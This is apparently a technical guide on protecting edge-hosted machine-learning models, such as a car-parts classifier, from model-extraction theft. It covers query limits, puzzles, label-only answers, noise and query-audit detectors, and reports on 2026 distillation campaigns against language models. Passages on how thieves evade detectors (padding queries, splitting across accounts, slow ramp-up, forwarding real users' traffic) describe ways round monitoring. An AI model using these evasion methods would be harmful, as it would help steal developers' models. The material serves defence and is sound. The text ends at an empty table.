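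Charging for each answer rarely deters theft. A rival would need 10,000 hours to build the catalogue, which would cost $200,000 at $20 an hour. The company would have to charge $4 a photograph for 50,000 queries to cost as much.

### Customers who need more

One of the 20 heavy users might be a dismantling yard that photographs everything it strips, 30,000 parts a month. After checking the business, the company can give the yard a separate, higher limit that applies only to the yard's own devices. Raising the limit for everybody would be a mistake. A daily cap near the yard's usual 1,000 would keep a thief with a stolen credential from using the month's allowance in one night. If the yard handles only two makes of car, the company can limit its account to answers about those makes.

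Fixed cameras are harder to limit. One that submits five frames a second sends 432,000 a day, so any query limit high enough for it to work is too high to prevent extraction. But a camera doesn't usually need the model's answer, so the server can send alerts directly to the control room and return only an acknowledgement to the camera. Someone who steals the camera's credential then learns nothing from the replies, however many pictures they submit.

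### Thirty sites with thirty allowances

Suppose a less careful developer allows every account 1,000 photographs a day, and runs the model at 30 edge sites. How well the limit works depends on whether the sites share their counts:

| How the sites count | Accounts | Answers available per day | Time to collect 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared count | 1 | 1,000 | 50 days |
| Each site separately | 1 | 30,000 | Under two days |
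| One shared count | 20 | 20,000 | Two and a half days |
| Each site separately | 20 | 600,000 | Under a day |

In the worst case, the thief has 600 separate allowances. Even if each allows only one answer a second, the thief can collect 50,000 answers in about 83 seconds.

With local breakout, the thief may need a phone in each area to reach all 30 sites. But if the developer also opens the sites to the internet, perhaps so that customers can use another site when theirs fails, a script on one computer can query them all.

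The developer can share the counts in three ways. One is a central counter, which receives a message about every photograph, then checks the total and deducts one in a single step. If these were separate steps, 30 sites could request the total at the same moment and all receive the answer that one query is left.

Alternatively, the centre can lease part of the quota to a site. When a mechanic's first photograph of the day arrives, the site requests 50 queries on that account, and the centre deducts them from the 1,000. The site then counts queries locally and requests another 50 when those are used up. A mechanic who sends 40 photographs a day needs only one lease, so 2,000 mechanics generate about 2,000 messages a day instead of 80,000.

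With periodic synchronisation, each site keeps its own count and exchanges totals with the others, say once a minute. Between exchanges, a site's token bucket can release 10 + 60 = 70 answers. A caller who has almost used up the daily allowance could take 70 from each of the 30 sites, or 2,100 in all, before the next exchange.

Assuming a round trip of 30 milliseconds to the centre, the methods compare as follows:

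| Method | Added delay | Most answers beyond the 1,000 | If a site loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | About 30 ms per photograph | None | It rejects everyone or stops counting |
| Leases of 50 queries | About 30 ms per lease | None | Each caller can use what remains of a lease |
| Totals exchanged every minute | Under 1 ms | About 2,100 | It counts alone, up to 1,000 per account |

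A thief who exploited the one-minute gap every day would collect 3,100 answers a day and finish in 16 days instead of 50. Without the token bucket, a server that gives 50 answers a second would use up a site's allowance of 1,000 in 20 seconds, so the 30 sites could release 30,000 answers before the first exchange.

Leases suit most edge sites best. Their main drawback is that unused queries can remain reserved at a site the customer has left. With leases of 50 queries, a mechanic who drives between three sites reserves at most 150 of 1,000 queries, which hardly matters, but a customer who legitimately uses all 30 sites would run out of leases after 20. Such a customer needs smaller leases, or sites that return unused queries. A site that has lost its link can't return any, so the centre must treat its leases as used until they expire. The developer can also send each site a lease every morning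 for its regular customers, who could then start work during an outage.

### When the thief has many accounts

Sharing query counts across sites doesn't help against a thief with many accounts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, cite distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported against its language models, with more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts. That is fewer than 700 per account on average, so a limit of 1,000 a day per account might not have stopped a typical one.

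A query budget for each account protects the model only if extra accounts are expensive or slow to use. The developer can apply a single budget to each verified business, however many accounts it opens. The developer can also start new accounts at 100 photographs a day, which is still more than twice what the mechanic sends. Twenty new accounts would then need 25 days to collect 50,000 answers, instead of two and a half. A cap on the combined use of all new accounts would slow a thief who opens hundreds, but it would also turn away honest customers during a busy launch. Query auditing is used to find out which accounts belong together.

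### Making callers do some computing

A server can also slow a thief by requiring some computation before it releases each answer. In the version Dziedzic and colleagues tested, the server sends a random string, and the caller has to find a suffix that gives the combined text a hash starting with *k* zero bits. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from a text, and nobody can predict it without doing the computation. The caller has to try about 2^*k* suffixes, so each extra zero bit doubles the work, but the server can check the result with one hash.

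If every caller got the same puzzle, honest users would suffer as much as thieves. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore adjust the difficulty to what the caller seems to be learning:

1. The owner trains a group of extra models on separate parts of the training data. The experiments used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 250 for handwritten digits.
2. These models vote on each query. A split vote suggests that the answer reveals more than a unanimous one would, so the query gets a higher cost.
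3. The server adds this to the account's total and compares the total with that of an ordinary customer after the same number of queries.
4. The further apart the two totals are, the harder the next puzzle. The time needed grows exponentially with the difference.

Pictures unlike the training data tend to split the vote, so an attacker who sends them soon gets hard puzzles. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

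| Caller | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds |
| Attacker with pictures from another dataset | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours |
| Attacker with pictures from another dataset | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 24 hours |
| Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days |
| MixMatch attacker with matching pictures | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds |

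The puzzles barely slow the most dangerous attacker. The MixMatch attack with matching pictures produced the best copy and took only 24% longer, about the same increase as for an honest user. A car-parts competitor with its own catalogue would be in much the same position.

Even the large increases cost little money. If a puzzle keeps one processor core busy and a rented core costs five cents an hour, the 24-hour attack costs about $1.20 in extra computing. An attacker can also divide the queries among several accounts to keep each account's total close to normal. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty separately for each query to prevent this, but leave the idea to future work.

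The experiments used server processors, so the burden on a phone has to be estimated. The puzzles added 3.8 milliseconds to each of the honest user's queries. If a phone needs five times as long and draws three watts, the puzzle work for each photograph uses about 0.06 joules. A typical phone battery stores about 54,000 joules, so the mechanic's 40 photographs a day make no noticeable difference.

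If the system mistook a mechanic for an attacker, at the attacker's 2.6 seconds per query, the mechanic's phone would need about 13 seconds for each photograph. Forty photographs would use about 3% of the battery, so the wait would be the bigger nuisance. For a battery-powered camera that sends five frames a second, even the easy puzzles would use nearly half a phone battery's worth of energy each day.

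The edge server must also run 50 additional models, which vote on every photograph. Dziedzic and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, comparing each query with stored representations of the training data, but every site must then hold those representations, which are also worth stealing. For most edge sites, a shared budget is simpler, and its effect on honest customers is more predictable.

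### Returning only a label

The API should return only what the customer's application uses. The car-parts app only has to show the name of a part or ask for another photograph, so it doesn't need a probability for every part in the catalogue. The server can return a name, such as "brake caliper", if the top score meets a threshold, and otherwise ask for another photograph.

The developer should fix that threshold rather than let callers choose one with each request. Otherwise, an attacker could send the same photograph repeatedly with different thresholds, halving the possible range of the hidden score each time. Ten queries would reveal the score to within about a thousandth.

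How much a label-only API protects a model depends on the kind of model. Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 827 queries to copy a binary logistic regression model using labels alone, compared with 41 using probabilities. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs. The label-only attack took 20 times as many queries but still fits within one day's allowance of 1,000. For small neural networks, they needed an average of 108,200 label-only queries to reach 99.16% agreement.

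Returning only labels protects deep image classifiers much less. In the ActiveThief experiments on CIFAR-10, an attacker needed about three times as many queries to make a similar copy from labels as from probabilities. *Caliber* tested copying a classifier that sorts small photographs into 100 categories, using 25,000 pictures much like its training data. A copy trained only on labels was 60.5% accurate, practically the same as one trained on full scores. The MixMatch attack also used only labels.

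*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that analyse networks of connected items. Its attack succeeded with few queries and only the labels the model returned, and changing 10% of those labels did not reliably prevent it.

Withholding scores is still worthwhile because it blocks the fastest attacks on simple models, and an application that doesn't use the scores loses nothing. But the developer shouldn't increase the query budget just because scores are withheld.

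Some servers return an embedding, a long list of numbers that describes the input, instead of a label. A face-matching system might do this so that its customer can compare two photographs. An embedding gives an attacker much more to imitate than a label. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* suggests returning only a similarity score or a shortened embedding. For face matching, the server could compare the photographs itself and return "same person" or "different person".

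### Why mild rounding barely helps

Some customers do need scores, perhaps to rank several possible parts. Rounding them seems like a natural compromise, but it protects simple models poorly. In the logistic-regression example, the API returned 0.269, 0.731 and 0.378, and the attacker recovered weights of 2 and 0.5. Here is what happens with fewer decimal places:

| Probabilities returned | First weight | Second weight | Bias |
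|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27, 0.73, 0.38 | 1.99 | 0.51 | −0.99 |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 | 1.69 | 0.44 | −0.85 |

If the API rounds its answers to two decimal places, the attacker can still recover almost the exact model. Rounding to one decimal place makes the copy less accurate, but its weights are still in the right order. For the input (1, 1), the copy predicts 0.78 where the original gives 0.82, and the API would round both to 0.8. More queries would reduce the error, because each rounded answer limits the weights to a range.

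Tramèr and colleagues found much the same on larger models. Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack against logistic regression with several classes. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it remained far better than the one that used only labels.

Decision trees responded differently, because the attack told leaves apart by their confidence scores, and rounding made different leaves' scores identical. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely disrupted the attack on most trees that choose a category, but two of them required rounding to two places. Rounding confidence scores did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the number itself identified the leaf.

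If a customer only needs a rough measure of the model's confidence, returning one of two or three bands, such as "likely" or "uncertain", reveals less than returning a decimal score. A developer who wants to keep decimal scores should first run a model-theft attack on the actual model.

### Adding noise, and averaging it away

The server can also make the scores slightly wrong instead of removing detail from them. In *Caliber*, the server adds random noise to the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities. The defender chooses how much accuracy to give up, and the method calculates the amount of noise from the typical gap between the model's top two scores. Across more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, the resulting accuracy was usually within about 1% of the chosen accuracy.

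Noise has an obvious weakness. If the server draws it afresh each time, an attacker can send the same photograph *M* times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by *M*. The *Caliber* experiments measured how well this works, using noise that cut the original classifier to about three-quarters of its normal accuracy:

| Times the attacker sent each photograph | Accuracy of the copy |
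|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.4% |
| No noise to remove | 60.5% |

Repeating each query 16 times removed practically all the protection that noise provided, but it also raised the number of queries from 25,000 to 400,000. At 1,000 queries a day, the attack would take more than a year instead of 25 days. Noise is therefore close to useless without a query limit, but it can make a strict limit much more effective.

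An API that returns only labels can also use noise to change some of them. In the same experiments, this lowered the copy's accuracy from 60.5% to 44.9%, but taking a majority vote over 64 repetitions of each query raised it to 56.0%.

To prevent averaging, the server can derive the noise from the photograph, so that the same picture always gets the same wrong answer. With this change, 16 repetitions left the copy at 50.3%. An attacker can still get new noise by altering a few pixels, which is more work but not very difficult. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) offers a partial solution for models that choose the best of several decisions. Its defence stores the answer given for each set of closely competing decisions and reuses it when a slightly altered query has the same competitors.

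Every site on an edge network has to add the same noise to its answer for a given photograph. If each of 30 sites draws its own noise, a thief can send the photograph once to every site and average the 30 answers, more than enough to recover a clean score. If the noise depends on the account, a thief with 20 accounts can average the answers in the same way. The sites should therefore compute the noise from the photograph and a secret key that they share. If they used the photograph alone, a thief who knew the method could calculate the noise and subtract it.

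### Noise that misleads the copy

Training a copy tends to average out random errors across similar pictures, even if the attacker never repeats a photograph. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) shows mathematically that independent noise slows an attacker much less than correlated noise. If the answers for similar pictures are all wrong in the same direction, more queries don't help the attacker, because the copy learns the error along with the model.

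One defence against model theft raises the score of whichever answer is most common among a caller's queries. Its developers tested it on a detector of hateful comments. Without a defence, an attacker could use 1,000 queries to train a copy with 85% accuracy, and shuffling the scores at random made little difference. With the new defence, the copy put almost every comment in one category and was practically useless. But an attacker who noticed the imbalance might correct it with a small set of hand-labelled comments, because the defence shifts the same score by the same amount each time.

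*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) bases the noise on what the caller has already asked. The server estimates how much of each category the caller's pictures have covered. Once that coverage passes a threshold, the server returns scores calculated to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. This is a query budget that limits coverage instead of the number of pictures, so edge sites would have to share it too. Chen and colleagues report better protection than earlier defences, with a relatively small loss of accuracy. They consider D-DAE and pBayes, two attacks that try to reconstruct the clean scores, the greatest threats to their method.

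Many of these calculations are too slow for a server that is supposed to answer in 20 milliseconds. *MISLEADER* (2025) relies on an ensemble of models, which a small site may not have room for. Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, need only one multiplication per answer. They multiply the list of probabilities by a fixed table that moves some of each category's probability to others, while usually leaving the top answer in place. Their results depend heavily on the attacker's pictures:

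| Target | Attacker's pictures | Copy's accuracy, no defence | If honest users lose 1 point | If honest users lose 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated | 85.2% | 61.8% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Matching | 91.8% | 84.1% | 77.5% |
| 200 bird species | Unrelated | 48.9% | 19.1% | 13.1% |
| 200 bird species | Matching | 62.1% | 36.4% | 26.3% |

The figures for birds are impressive, but the attackers in this table trained on the altered scores as they received them. An attacker could instead keep only the top answer, which must still be right nearly as often as before if honest users lose just one point. At least for pictures like those customers send, such a defence can't protect a model much better than an API that returns only labels. Wu and colleagues took the idea of the table from research on learning from mislabelled data, and an attacker could use that field's methods to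 estimate such a table and correct for it.

### What honest users lose

Adding noise to a model's answers can hurt customers more than the thief. In the *Caliber* experiments, the strongest noise setting cut the original classifier's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%, a loss of 16.8 points. The accuracy of a copy trained on the noisy answers fell from 59.7% to 49.3%, a loss of 10.4 points, which left the copy more accurate than those answers. The mildest setting lowered accuracy by 3.3 points for honest users and 1.9 points for the copy.

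The results for language models were more favourable to the defender. An attacker used a larger model's scores for the answer choices in 12,042 multiple-choice questions to improve three smaller models. Without noise, the smaller models' accuracy rose by 3.1 to 7.0 points. With the strongest noise, the two better models ended slightly less accurate than they started, and the weakest gained 2.3 points. The test covered only scores for fixed choices, not written replies.

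*Let Them Steal* (2026) concludes that the loss of accuracy makes such defences hard to use where quality matters. For this reason, *Caliber* adds noise only to answers for accounts that a detector has flagged. A mechanic flagged by mistake gets worse answers for a while instead of losing the service, so the developer can flag accounts on weaker evidence than a ban would require. But the mechanic may order the wrong part without knowing that the server altered the answer, and needs a way to complain.

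*Caliber* advises against using this kind of noise in safety-critical systems. At a remote site with intrusion detection, a deliberately wrong "no person" result could do more harm than a stolen model, so the operator should keep the answers accurate and limit who receives them.

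## Auditing queries for signs of extraction

A thief who sends 50,000 photographs from 50 accounts over a month stays within every limit that an honest mechanic does. To find that thief, the developer has to examine which pictures each account sends and compare the accounts. Researchers have tested methods for this on benchmark pictures, on decision trees hosted by BigML and on logs from a public chatbot, but not on an operator's edge server. Tests on real services are rare in general. In a review of 120 studies of language-model services, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services less than half as often as they evaluate attacks.

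### What to record for each query

For the car-parts model, a useful log might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Use in an audit | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, token identifier, key fingerprint | Account 4817, one phone | Groups queries by caller | A year |
| Site and time | Leeds, 09:42 | Reveals use of many sites, or use all night | A year |
| Model and version | Car parts, version 12 | Identifies what the answers could copy | A year |
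| Type of answer | Label only, unaltered | Shows how much each answer revealed | A year |
| Label returned | "Brake caliper" | Shows how much of the catalogue the caller has covered | 90 days |
| Feature vector | 256 numbers | Lets a detector compare pictures | 90 days |
| Photograph | None, unless the account is under review | Lets a person check an alarm | 14 days |

The retention periods are judgement calls. A single account limited to 5,000 photographs a month needs ten months to collect 50,000, so the basic record has to be kept for about a year. Detectors that compare this week's traffic with earlier weeks need two or three months of feature vectors.

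A feature vector is a list of numbers that the model computes while producing its answer, and similar pictures get similar vectors. Storing it takes no extra computation and little space. At four bytes a number, a vector of 256 numbers takes one kilobyte, so 80,000 photographs a day produce 80 megabytes of vectors, or 7.2 gigabytes in 90 days. The photographs, at 100 kilobytes each, would take 720 gigabytes over the same period. The server doesn't need to store vectors for cameras that receive only an acknowledgement.

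A new version of the model computes different vectors, which the developer can't compare with the old ones. The simplest solution is to compute the logged vectors with one small, separate network that stays the same across versions and sites, though this takes a little extra processing.

### What privacy law and site storage allow

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any of these records that relate to an identifiable person. It requires a company to collect only the data necessary for its purpose and to delete them when they are no longer necessary, but it sets no fixed retention period. Preventing theft can be a lawful purpose if the company can justify each field and tells its users about the purpose. The GDPR still applies to a log that uses account numbers instead of names if somebody can link the numbers back to people.

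A photograph of a brake caliper reveals little about anybody unless a face or a number plate is in the background. Face and voice recognition raise much harder privacy problems, because a vector that a company uses to identify someone by face or voice is biometric data, which the GDPR allows companies to process only under narrow conditions. The words in a recording may also reveal an illness or a political opinion. A developer can log a vector that represents the kind of request rather than the speaker, but should test whether someone could still use it to tell speakers apart. People can sometimes reconstruct a rough face or sentence from a vector, so the vectors need the same protection as the original images and recordings.

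Logs are harder to manage at edge sites, because keeping one at each of 30 sites means encrypting 30 logs and searching all of them when a customer asks for deletion. A site can instead keep only each account's latest vectors and send the rest to one central store. If the sites are in several countries, rules on international transfers may then apply. The contract should state whether the operator's staff, who run the host, may read the log.

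### Early detectors, 2017 to 2023

The detectors of these years are mostly of historical interest, but later work took over their ideas and some of their weaknesses.

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, tried to measure how much of a decision tree a caller had already learned. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each leaf. For every caller and leaf, the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each feature that the caller has sent, which marks out a box inside the region. The extraction status is then

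Σ *pᵢ* × (volume of the caller's boxes in class *i*) / (total volume of class *i*),

where *pᵢ* is the share of the training data in class *i*. Suppose a tree has two equally common classes, and a caller's boxes fill 20% of one and 10% of the other. The status is 15%.

A second version of the monitor trains its own tree on the caller's queries and the answers they received. It then compares how accurately that tree and the original classify a set of test examples.

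The monitor can also assess callers as a group. In a simulation with ten thieves who each sent 1,000 queries, the best-informed single thief had a status of 28%, the best-informed group of three 51% and the best-informed group of five 69%. Kesarwani and colleagues did not report how often honest callers would set off a warning. The box method probably overestimates what some callers know, because two queries at opposite corners of a region fill the whole box.

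Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looked at the spacing of a caller's pictures instead. For each new picture, the detector:

1. takes the label that the model gave it;
2. measures the distance, pixel by pixel, to the nearest earlier picture from the same caller with the same label;
3. adds that distance to the caller's list;
4. once the list has more than 100 distances, removes extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a bell curve.

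The last step uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

*W* = (Σ *aᵢx*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

The *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, *x̄* is their average, and the *aᵢ* are constants calculated from the bell curve. A *W* near 1 means the distances fit the bell curve well, and the detector raises an alarm when *W* falls below a chosen threshold. Some attacks take a few real pictures and alter each by a fixed amount, so their distances cluster around a few values and *W* drops.

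On handwritten digits, *PRADA* detected two such attacks after 120 to 130 queries, with no false alarms among the simulated honest callers. On road signs it took 430 to 440 queries, with false alarms in 0.1% of blocks of 50 queries. That rate excludes honest callers such as a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. These sequences triggered many false alarms, which suggests that edge cameras, or a mechanic who photographs one caliper from five angles, could trigger them too.

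*PRADA* raised its alarms shortly after the attacks switched from real pictures to altered ones, but an attacker who uploads a public photo collection never makes that switch. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested *PRADA* against both kinds of attack on road signs, in blocks of 500 queries. *PRADA* flagged 97% of the blocks from an attack with altered pictures, none from *Knockoff Nets*, which uses public photos, and 9% of honest blocks.

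The detector that Yao and colleagues proposed, FDINet, measures how far a picture's features lie from typical training pictures. It takes the label the model gave, selects 20 to 100 training pictures that the model confidently gives the same label, and calculates

*Iⱼˡ* = ‖*Fˡ*(*x*) − *Fˡ*(*xⱼ*)‖,

the distance between the new picture *x* and each typical picture *xⱼ* at layer *l* of the model. With 100 typical pictures and five layers, this gives 500 distances. A small network trained on examples of normal and unrelated pictures classifies each query from its distances, and the detector raises an alarm if it labels too large a share of a batch as suspicious.

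With batches of 50 queries, FDINet detected all the *Knockoff Nets* batches on road signs with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it detected 80% and wrongly flagged 4.1% of honest batches. The CIFAR-10 test was harder because the attacker's pictures partly overlapped with the model's subject. False alarms also accumulate across batches. A mechanic who sends 40 photographs a day completes 24 batches of 50 in a month. If each batch has an independent 4.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that month is 1 − 0.959²⁴, or about 63%.

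### Comparing a caller's pictures with the training data

A more recent detector, account-aware distribution discrepancy (ADD), needs no training or examples of attacks. In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start by observing that a model gives every picture one of its labels, even if none fits. It may label a sofa as a brake caliper, but the sofa's features won't resemble those of real calipers.

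Before the service opens, the developer calculates the average feature vector of the training pictures in each class, and how the features vary around it. The detector keeps each account's latest *N* vectors and groups them by the label the model gave. For each class *c* it calculates the squared Fréchet distance between the caller's pictures and the training pictures:

*d_c* = ‖*μᵣ* − *μₐ*‖² + tr(Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^½)

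Here *μ* is an average, Σ is a covariance matrix that describes the variation, *r* stands for the training data and *a* for the account. With only one feature, *d* is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose training pictures of calipers average 5 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 1. A mechanic's pictures of calipers average 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so *d* = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. A thief's pictures of sofas and dogs that the model labeled as calipers average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, so *d* = 4 + 1 = 5.

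The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number *n_c* of pictures in each class:

score = Σ (*n_c* / *N*) × *d_c*

The audit compares queries class by class, so a garage that photographs only brakes doesn't look suspicious for ignoring the rest of the catalogue.

In a longer paper, *D-ADD* (2025), Mei and colleagues added a correction for honest pictures taken in unfamiliar conditions, such as a different camera or background. It moves each vector part of the way towards the averages of the classes that the model considers likely. Both papers set the threshold so that 95% of honest queries pass, which means that 5% raise a false alarm:

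| Target model | Honest caller's pictures | Thief's pictures | Missed by ADD (window) | Missed by the corrected version (window) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same source as the training data | CIFAR-100 | 0% (8) | 0.03% (16) |
| CIFAR-100 | Same source | CIFAR-10 | 11.1% (256) | 4.8% (32) |
| Handwritten digits | Digits from another collection | Clothing | 8.0% (16) | 2.0% (16) |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another collection | CIFAR-100 | 1.1% (16) | 5.7% (16) |

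The correction helped in the second and third cases but made the fourth worse, so a developer should test both versions on real customers' pictures. *PRADA* missed over 95% in the first case and 49% in the fourth.

ADD suits an edge site well in other respects. It added less than 5 milliseconds to each query on a desktop graphics card. Its window of 64 vectors for each account takes 64 kilobytes, so a gigabyte holds the windows of about 16,000 accounts. *PRADA* stored whole pictures, so it needed up to 30 megabytes for each client in the road-sign tests, even though each picture was under 10 kilobytes.

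When ADD flagged a query, Mei and colleagues returned a random label. A copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier then reached 12.4% accuracy, barely better than guessing, compared with 87.1% without the defence. The original classifier's accuracy for honest users didn't change. But random labels are too harsh a response where false alarms are common.

This approach depends on honest callers' pictures resembling the training data more than a thief's do, an assumption Mei and colleagues state openly. They argue that a thief with good pictures has little reason to steal the model. That is true if the pictures are labelled, but a thief with unlabelled pictures can use the API to label them. The car-parts company's competitor has a catalogue of unlabelled photographs that look just like a mechanic's, and ADD would probably score them as normal.

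### How thieves avoid the detectors

The simplest evasion is to mix useful queries with ordinary ones. Juuti and colleagues estimated that a thief who knew everything about *PRADA* would need three to ten extra queries for each useful one. Evading FDINet took 2.5 to 5.8 times the original number of queries. The extra queries therefore hardly hinder a thief unless there is a strict query budget.

ADD seems to resist padding better, although the tests assumed that the thief had few suitable pictures. The thief's copy reached only 27.5% accuracy when 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 pictures were mixed into the unrelated ones. A copy trained on the 5,000 genuine pictures alone reached 70.5%, so this thief would do better to send only those.

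A thief can also choose or alter pictures so that they look more normal. When Yao and colleagues adjusted each picture until its features resembled those of training pictures, FDINet's detection of *Knockoff Nets* on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to between 32% and 51%. Pal and colleagues suggested evading the coverage monitor by picking less informative queries and staying within a limited part of the input space. Such evasion usually makes the copy somewhat worse, since the most ordinary-looking queries tend to be the least useful for training it.

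Splitting queries among accounts defeats any detector that checks each account separately. ADD is somewhat more resistant because it needs so few queries. If it could classify an account after 16 pictures, a thief sending 50,000 queries would need more than 3,300 accounts to stay below that number on each. The car-parts company has fewer customers than that. But needing few queries helps only if the thief's pictures look unusual.

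Yao and colleagues looked for colluding accounts by using a statistical test to compare the feature distances of every pair of clients. If the test found no clear difference, they treated the pair as colluding. They report over 91% accuracy among 100 clients, with 2 to 20 of them colluding. But even with 20 colluders, a test that never found collusion would be 96% accurate, because only 190 of the 4,950 possible pairs would be colluding. Each client had also sent 50,000 queries, enough for one account to copy the model alone.

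### Looking for accounts that move together

The most informative recent work deals with language models, and nobody has yet repeated it on images. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ignore accounts altogether and ask whether a block of traffic differs from normal traffic. They turn each query into a vector and calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

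MMD² = average similarity within the new block + average similarity within normal traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both blocks of traffic come from the same mixture of users, the three terms cancel. The developer sets the threshold by comparing blocks of normal traffic with one another, which requires no examples of attacks.

With blocks of 1,500 queries, the method flagged 0.3% of honest blocks. It detected every block in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an attacker, 93.7% of blocks in which a tenth did, and 59.0% of blocks in which a twentieth did. In a test on part of the data, shrinking the blocks from 1,500 queries to 100 cut the detection rate from 93.6% to 4.8% when a tenth of the queries came from an attacker. *PRADA*, in its original form, did no better than chance, raising alarms on 51.6% of honest text streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams.

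Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tackled the harder problem of finding the accounts behind a campaign, using real conversations from a public chatbot log. The most robust of the detectors works in weekly steps:

1. It summarises each account's queries as a vector and subtracts what was normal in the preceding four weeks, which leaves the account's deviation.
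2. It stretches or shrinks all deviations to the same length, so that only their direction counts.
3. It compares every pair of accounts and picks out the group whose deviations point most nearly the same way.
4. It scores how closely that group concentrates on a topic, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores from past weeks.

The second step counters padding. If half of an account's queries are ordinary, its deviation is half as long but points in the same direction.

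Khilar fixed the detector's design and then tested it once on 17 later weeks, adding 50 colluding accounts that each sent no more queries than a typical user. The detector found campaigns built from a public set of maths problems in every week, with a false-alarm rate of 1.9%. When half the queries were padding, it found the campaigns in 50% to 57% of weeks, or 96% when it monitored all the week's accounts together. On earlier weeks, detectors that judged each account alone had found almost nothing.

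Honest users also act together, which limits what such a detector can do. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problem, and a safety recall might send hundreds of garages to photograph the same brake. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than every honest group that week. In one test, ten accounts that were only running a standard maths benchmark set off the alarm every week.

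The hardest campaign to find used real users' questions and simply asked the useful ones more often. Khilar calculates that, over *n* queries, such a thief can add only about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*n* ln(1/*α*))

useful queries beyond those that ordinary users would send anyway, where *p* is the useful share of normal traffic and *α* is the false-alarm rate. With *p* = 1.48%, *α* = 1% and 19,680 queries over twelve weeks, that is 51 extra queries on top of about 291. The formula assumes a monitor that already knows which accounts to watch, so a real thief has more room. In practice, this campaign escaped every detector, but hiding had a price. In Khilar's tests, no campaign that escaped all the detectors gave the copy more than 42% of the improvement that an undisguised one did. The figure comes from one small language model and one maths test, so it may not hold elsewhere.

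A thief can evade the detector more effectively by starting slowly and increasing the volume over several weeks, so that the thief's queries become part of the traffic the detector treats as normal. This tactic cut detection from 98% of weeks to 32%. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in their method, which flagged 62.7% of honest blocks once 5% of the reference traffic came from attackers. The developer should therefore keep an old, checked sample of traffic alongside the recent one and compare new traffic with both.

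In Khilar's successful tests, colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector had both a low false-alarm rate and a useful detection rate. Fifty thieves alongside the car-parts company's 2,000 mechanics would make up 2.4% of the accounts.

### How developers linked accounts in 2026

The large extraction campaigns made public in 2026 all targeted cloud services for language models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running campaigns through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed a later, larger campaign to operators linked to Alibaba. It involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July and peaked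 at nearly 3 million a day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation.

That campaign used just over 3,500 accounts, so each sent an average of about 43,000 queries, or some 470 a day. According to Khilar's summary of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. An attempt to copy the car-parts model this way would be easy to notice, since each account would send as many queries as a dozen mechanics.

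A second campaign in the same report was much less conspicuous. It forwarded real customers' requests, almost 300,000 in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. A car-parts competitor could do the same by launching its own app, forwarding real mechanics' photographs of broken parts to the original model and keeping the answers. Khilar points out that if forwarded traffic has the same statistical pattern as direct traffic, no analysis of the queries alone can separate the two.

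Developers then have to rely on evidence outside the queries. Khilar lists network, payment and device data as the usual first ways to link accounts, though a determined thief can disguise all of them. For a mobile app, the developer can also check whether several accounts share a phone, appeared on the same day or sent identical image files. Linking even some of the accounts is valuable. When Khilar revealed 30% of a campaign's accounts to the detector, it found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although this test assumed that the developer knew the campaign's size and had an ideal threshold.

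Khilar also simulated a more active test, in which the developer slows a suspected group at randomly chosen times and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. The test took twelve weeks and exposed every campaign that shifted its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

### Analysis at each site or at the centre

Suppose the car-parts company's 80,000 daily photographs arrive evenly at 30 sites, about 2,670 at each. A thief adds 1,670 a day, enough to collect 50,000 in a month:

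| | At each site | At the centre |
|---|---|---|
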